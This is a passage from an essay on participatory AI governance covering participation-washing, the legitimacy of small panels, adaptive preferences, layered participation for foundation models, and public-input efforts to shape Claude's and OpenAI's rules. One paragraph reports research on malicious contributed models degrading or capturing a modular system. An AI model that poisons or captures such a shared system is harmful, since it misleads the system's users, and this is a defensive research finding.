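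WeBuildAI's participants had more influence over an algorithm's decisions, at least in the version that Lee and colleagues tested. The mapping participants could not alter Avola, but they could question whether the city was checking it properly, which WeBuildAI never asked its participants to consider. Much of the participants' power in both projects came from positions they already held. For example, an ombudsman who learns in a workshop that the city doesn't track errors can open an investigation, while a campaigner has to persuade someone else to act.

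### Participation-washing

Critics worry that organisations will use the word "participatory" to make their decisions look more democratic than they are. Mona Sloane and colleagues call this participation-washing. Kim and colleagues summarise the criticism that participatory methods can benefit designers at participants' expense and manufacture consent for undemocratic decisions.

Sloane's group distinguishes three meanings of "participation". Participation as work is labour that a system depends on, such as labelling pictures, whether or not the workers have any say over its use. Participation as consultation means asking people for their views at particular moments. Participation as justice means a lasting relationship in which people share power over what gets built. The villagers who recorded speech for Microsoft in India were doing work, and the 26 people who weighed the aims of heart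 transplantation were consulted. PACT, which lets community representatives end a project, comes closer to participation as justice.

The word "participatory" can be used very broadly. In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) contacted 236 researchers, collected 61 language models from them and made up to 32 of the models work together. They call the result participatory AI built by "diverse stakeholders", and they acknowledge that all the contributors were academics. Contributors can withdraw their models, which is a real form of control. But a reader who saw only the word "participatory" might imagine patients or welfare recipients taking part.

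Work does not always mean exploitation, and who decides what the work is for matters more than the type of task. Kim and colleagues describe a campaign in which workers pooled data on their pay to investigate how an algorithm set it. Like labellers, they supplied data, but for an inquiry that workers led.

### When two hours are better than nothing

Many researchers would like to share more power than they do. One of Delgado's interviewees admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. They also said that participants have lives of their own and can't help make every decision. Short deadlines, company targets and the pressure to publish also limited what the interviewees could offer.

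The reply is often right about design. A three-hour workshop was long enough for someone to raise the problem of old records in Avola. In Amsterdam, the developers removed age from Smart Check after the Participation Council objected to it. Neither group had the final say, but each pointed out something worth fixing.

Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation is worse than none. It can take people's time and give them nothing back, strengthen whoever is already powerful in a community, or crowd out more serious involvement. In Amsterdam, for example, the Council wanted the city to stop the project, but the city improved it and carried on. Two hours of consultation may do a lot of such harm if they replace a vote, but they do none if nobody would otherwise have been asked.

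Deeper participation has its own drawbacks. WeBuildAI asked participants for four or five sessions over a year, paid them $10 an hour, and lost a third of them. A process that demands more time will tend to favour people with time to spare. Participation also gets harder as systems grow. The participants in Pittsburgh could think through eight factors, but Lee and colleagues accept that a model with hundreds would need new methods. Delgado and colleagues add that a model of someone's judgement may go out of date.

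Influence over a design also does little good if nobody maintains the system. Kim and colleagues interviewed five researchers with experience of participatory projects, and three said that tools they had built for charities were no longer in use. Some tools fell out of use when the researchers moved to other universities, others when the charity changed how it collected data. One interviewee said there is little money for maintaining systems once they are built. The charities sometimes gained in other ways, such as new funding or better records. Kim and colleagues interviewed only five people, drawn from their own networks, so the interviews can't show how often such tools fall out of use.

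Delgado and colleagues recommend that each project specify how much authority participants will have. The phone charity could tell mothers that their panel will decide the wording of the messages and can veto any new use of their data, but that the board will set the budget. A mother who knows this in advance can judge whether the panel is worth two hours of her evening.

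## Does participation make the outcome legitimate?

Even if a charity tells its mothers exactly what their panel will decide, the mothers outside the panel may ask why they should accept the result. A decision is legitimate, in the sense at issue here, if the people it binds have good reason to accept it even when they would have chosen something else. Supporters of participation often argue in three steps:

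1. People should have a say in what governs them.
2. A participatory process gives them that say.
3. So the result of the process has authority over them.

Legitimacy in this sense is different from acceptance. People may fail to object to an unfair decision because they have never heard of it, or they may protest against a fair one. Campaigners often mention the two together. For example, Davies warns in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that AI policy made without the people it affects "will lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". A company might avoid the backlash through good advertising, but the advertising would not give it any authority.

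### Who is owed a say

In *The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) give four reasons why people should help to govern AI. First, democratic decisions should include the people they affect. Second, models that generalise from large datasets can miss the values of minorities. Third, if a few companies filter everyone's information, they could narrow what people believe. Fourth, the public produced the data that AI systems learn from.

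The first reason is strongest for systems that people can't avoid. An Amsterdam resident who needed welfare had to accept whatever checks the city used, but a mother who dislikes a charity's recorded messages can hang up. The charity doesn't govern her as a welfare office does, but it should still ask her opinion because the messages are meant to help her.

The argument from data supports a narrower claim. People whose recordings make a speech system possible have a good case for payment, or for some control over the recordings. It is less clear why having once written a web page should give someone a vote on how a hospital uses a chatbot. Even someone who fully accepts that providing data earns a say still has to decide who "the people" are, which is known as the boundary problem.

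### Forty mothers for 200,000

The second step looks doubtful when a few dozen people speak for thousands. Suppose a charity as large as ARMMAN draws 40 of its 200,000 mothers by lot and asks them to choose between two rules for allocating calls. If 60 per cent of all the mothers favour the first rule, a majority of the panel will favour the second about 7 times in 100, and it will split evenly about 6 times in 100. These figures would be almost the same for two million mothers, because the error depends on the size of the panel. If the panel had 400 members, a majority would almost never favour the second rule.

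So small numbers alone are a fairly weak objection. How organisers choose participants matters more, and in most projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, the leaders chose them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) point out in *Power to the People?* that invitations typically miss the worst-off, including people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. A lottery helps only if the women it selects can afford to come.

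Forty mothers who spend two weekends questioning doctors and engineers will learn a great deal, as intended, but their conclusions will no longer show what the other 199,960 mothers think. Defenders of such panels reply that the conclusions show what the others would think if they had the same time and information. That is a good reason to take the panel's advice seriously, but the other mothers did not choose its members and can't dismiss them.

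### Three projects and the limits of participation

Birhane and colleagues examined three projects in which participants had different kinds of power. In the first, run by the Masakhane community, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to improve machine translation for African languages. Anyone could join, and participants moved freely between roles and voted on meeting agendas. They produced test sets for translating English into 39 African languages. But companies with more data and computing power could profit from the results without helping the languages' speakers.

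Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and labelled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies and set rules to keep control of the data and any technology built from it. Their influence lasted longer than Masakhane's because they kept control of data that companies wanted.

The third, the Data Cards Playbook, provides activities and templates for documenting datasets. It fixes participants' roles and tasks in advance, so participants can improve a dataset's description but have little or no room to question its purpose. Better documentation would not stop someone from using the data in a system that targets refugees.

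Birhane and colleagues conclude that participation run by companies or other private bodies cannot replace democratic politics, especially where the state enforces a decision by coercion. They also note that British administrators in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and claimed that this made their rule legitimate. So the involvement of local people does not prove that a community consents.

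Benefits such as confidence and shared knowledge are hard to measure, so an accountant may wrongly judge participation a waste of money. The same difficulty makes it hard to check an organiser's claim to have empowered people.

### What a panel has no authority to decide

Even a perfectly representative panel could make a decision that nobody should have to accept. Suppose the 40 mothers vote 35 to 5 for the charity to tell husbands which health messages their wives have played. The five who objected, and thousands of women who weren't on the panel, have a right to medical privacy that the vote can't take away.

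One reply is to treat rights as limits on what the panel can decide. The panel may choose the wording of the messages, the hour of the calls and who gets them first, but it can't vote on giving away private information. This works well for a phone project, because most of its decisions violate nobody's rights. Someone has to write the list of rights, though, and the charity should not be able to add to it whenever it dislikes a proposal. The charity could instead use the rights already in national law and human rights treaties.

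Expert knowledge sets another limit. Mothers can't settle by a vote whether iron tablets prevent anaemia, or whether a model's scores are calibrated. Bachmann and colleagues suggest a sensible division of labour. They think the details of a model's architecture are typically too specialised for the public to decide directly, but people may well have views on properties that depend on it, such as how easily staff can explain a decision or how much the system harms the environment. Engineers would then describe what would be lost under each option, and the panel would say which loss it minds least.

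Participation makes the outcome legitimate only if the panel hears a fair account. An engineer who introduces the simpler model as "the outdated one" steers the panel away from it. Letting the panel call its own experts would help, although it takes longer and the members may not know whom to call.

### When people have learned to want less

A well-informed, sincere panel can still ask for too little. People in lasting hardship may adjust their wishes to what they can get, and philosophers call these adjusted wishes adaptive preferences. Sen and Nussbaum both used this point to argue against judging people's lives by how satisfied they say they are.

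Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Sen did not believe the widows were really so much healthier. Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about it until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently.

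If the charity's mothers have never known a clinic where staff treated them well, they might sincerely approve a poor phone service. That weakens the third step of the argument, because their approval may reflect the hardship the project was supposed to relieve.

The idea is easy to abuse. An official who dislikes the panel's answer could dismiss it as adaptive, and a woman who asks for a better phone line instead of a hospital may have judged the budget correctly. Widening people's options is usually better than overruling them. The charity could tell the mothers what women in other districts receive, arrange a visit to a good clinic and ask again. If they still prefer the modest service, the charity has much less reason to doubt them. Meanwhile, guaranteed basic entitlements, such as those PACT protects, would limit the harm from asking for too little.

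### Leaving it to elected government

These limits could be reasons to leave the final decision to an elected government, which has civil servants to advise it, courts to enforce rights against it and voters who can remove it. Birhane and colleagues take roughly this view of decisions that belong in law. They argue that decision-makers in a democracy must answer to citizens, which gives citizens a stronger position than people invited to a workshop.

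That argument is convincing for welfare and policing, but an election shows very little about what voters think of any one system. Hardly anyone votes based on the cut-off for investigating a benefit claim, and Amsterdam's councillors heard about Smart Check only after years of work on it. Many foreign residents also cannot vote, and some aid projects operate in countries without free elections.

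The two sources of authority can work together. An elected body could authorise a project, set its limits and let a panel decide matters within them. The panel's decisions would then have authority partly because an accountable government had delegated it, and partly because the people affected by the decisions had helped to make them.

### Can the participants refuse?

The first decision on Bachmann and colleagues' list is whether to use AI at all, and they accept that the best solution may involve no technology. Participants often have no say in that decision. Amsterdam's Participation Council asked the city to stop Smart Check, but the city continued with it.

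If participants can choose between versions of a system but can't reject them all, the organisers can fairly claim support for one version over the others, but not for the project itself.

Giving every affected group a veto would go too far. Landlords could block a model used to find illegal rents. Kidney patients can't refuse every way of ranking them, because someone still has to decide who gets the 120 kidneys. A veto makes more sense when the existing arrangement can continue and the people who refuse are the ones who would bear the risk. In other cases, it seems enough to require that someone accountable to the affected people has the power to stop the project and must hear and answer their objections before deciding.

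The power to refuse often depends on what people own. The Māori speakers could turn companies away because they held the recordings. A welfare applicant who withholds her bank statements may get no benefits. A legal right to object is therefore more necessary for people who depend on a service than for people who can do without it.

### Models that a company has already shaped

So far, the panel and the system have belonged to the same project. But many projects now build on a general-purpose model, which a company trains once for many uses. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes two health projects that use its model, Claude. The World Health Organization's Africa office uses it to produce a report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an International Rescue Committee team used it to turn clinic registers into digital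 dashboards. These showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care, but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

Women at those clinics could help decide what the dashboards should show, but a local workshop could not give them any control over how Anthropic trained Claude to handle medical uncertainty or prioritize instructions.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues proposed an answer to this problem in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose, because useful participation depends on a particular setting. They therefore divide the work into three layers:

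- The foundation is the general-purpose model.
- The subfloor is the shared tools, standards and governance for one field, such as clinical care, financial services or journalism.
- The surface is a particular use, which the people it affects can help to shape.

In maternal health, mothers could decide at the surface how one charity's chatbot addresses them and when it passes them to a nurse. At the subfloor, many charities, midwives and patients could agree on what such chatbots must never advise. They could also write shared test questions about bleeding or high blood pressure, so that each charity wouldn't have to discover the same dangerous answers on its own.

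The subfloor is the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives people something specific to discuss and lets many projects share the result. But somebody has to pay for it, and the company still controls the foundation. If a new version of the model answers questions about contraception less readily, the charities could detect the change with their tests and complain or switch to another model, but they could not make the company reverse it.

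### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Some companies have asked the public what principles their AI models should follow. Anthropic trains Claude partly with a constitution, a written account of how the model should behave. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to create one from public input. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the method.

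The organisers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, the online tool vTaiwan used, to vote on one another's proposed rules. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, and participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 were left.

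Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. Suppose one group contains 70 per cent of the participants. If everyone in it and half of the other group back a statement, 85 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is 1 × 0.5 = 0.50. A statement backed by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have gone into the constitution.

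A proposal backed by a large majority could fail under this scoring if the other group disagreed, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it calls this a kind of majority rule. But the scoring protected only minorities that showed up as a separate group. If 5 per cent of participants held an unusual view and otherwise voted like everyone else, it did not protect them.

The organisers also set the cut-off. They kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that they could compare the two documents. According to Anthropic, about half of their values overlapped.

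Huang and colleagues then trained one model on each constitution. The publicly shaped model showed less bias in tests covering nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and math tests, so public input need not make a model less capable. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the issue positively where the other model refused to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles.

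The exercise had little visible influence on the Claude that people used. Anthropic reported in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added one principle from this research, on disability rights. Even if it had adopted all the principles, people in Burkina Faso would have been using a model with rules that only Americans had chosen.

### OpenAI asks about its rules

OpenAI's exercise covered more countries. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, reviewed replies to sensitive questions. Each participant ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 questions and explained their choices. Participants had to be able to read English.

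OpenAI compared the participants' rankings with those of a language model instructed to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure is weak evidence that people endorse the rules, because the participants never reviewed the Spec. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

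Researchers and software turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. OpenAI explained that someone ranking single replies can't see some dangers, such as a permissive rule that lets people spread political manipulation on a mass scale. Relying on experts to spot such dangers is reasonable, but these experts worked for a company with a commercial interest in the outcome. OpenAI also did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it acknowledged that such an automated process might not offer enough legitimacy.

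*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis, shows how much a summary can leave out. Participants had also written and rated criteria for good replies. The full collection has about 15 criteria per question, some contradictory, while a shorter version keeps at most four compatible ones. One question asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the reply to include the Islamic context, while others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The shorter version includes neither request.

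The researchers acknowledge that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives". They also tested both versions on new replies. When two replies had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the crowd's averaged ranking about 75 per cent of the time. So criteria that match a crowd's averaged ranking fairly well can still be a poor guide to what any one member wants.

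### Who wrote Claude's constitution

Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution in January 2026. The new version, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), credits Amanda Askell with writing most of it, Joe Carlsmith with writing significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah with drafting much of the material on what Claude is. Dozens of other Anthropic staff commented. The company also collected feedback from several Claude models, and in many cases the human authors started from text those models generated. The document thanks 16 outside commenters by name, among them AI researchers, legal scholars, a priest and a bishop.

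Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* mentions advice from outside experts but no public survey or vote. The constitution's new format may also make a vote harder. The old constitution was a list of separate principles, much like the statements people voted on in 2023, while the new one is a document of more than 80 pages that explains its reasons and leaves much to judgement.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects that the document lets Anthropic decide, and that its thoroughness makes it seem to settle matters that should stay open to public debate. The first objection is accurate, but the second is weaker, because a vaguer document would give critics less to argue with and leave Anthropic with just as much power. Anthropic still doesn't have to change anything in response to criticism.

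In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council but leaves its precise form for further discussion. Whether the council would share power with a company depends largely on whether the company could overrule it.

### Many models instead of one

Another way to loosen a company's control is to build a system from many people's models, as Feng and colleagues did with models they collected from academics. Their June 2026 proposal would let contributors withdraw their models and set conditions on their use. That is more control than people usually have over writing that has gone into a company's training data.

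But the researchers state that their work "does not implement collective governance". They assembled and ran the systems themselves, and participating meant agreeing to let them include an existing model. They suggest that the contributed models could one day rank options and combine the rankings by Borda's method, as in WeBuildAI. People who can't train a model would still need another way to take part.

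Open contribution also makes a system easier to capture. When the researchers put two malicious models in a pool of eight, accuracy fell by as much as 73 per cent for a method that sends each question to a single model. One contributor could also take over such methods by submitting many copies of the same model, much as Baum feared that someone might copy AI voters. Methods that combined the models more closely were better at resisting both problems. A project that invites public contributions would therefore need rules on who may join and how much each contributor counts.

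### A citizens' track

The campaign for a citizens' track tries to connect local participation with international policy. Its supporters launched it in July 2026 alongside the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended the Dialogue, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries.

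The campaign wants communities around the world to hold assemblies on AI and international bodies to create what Davies calls "docking points", where officials would hear and consider the results. It asks funders to pay for the assemblies and the institutions that would link them. By September 2026 it was organising workshops to design a toolkit for running assemblies, according to its website, Citizens' Track on AI.

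An assembly could include people whom the company exercises missed, such as women in Burkina Faso who don't read English. They could also raise questions that nobody had put in a survey, including whether their clinics should use AI at all. But if officials only have to hear and consider an assembly's conclusions, the process is what Arnstein calls consultation, because they remain free to reject them. The Geneva meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, which does not bind Anthropic or OpenAI. To change how a company trains its models, an assembly would have to persuade the company, or a government with the power to regulate it.
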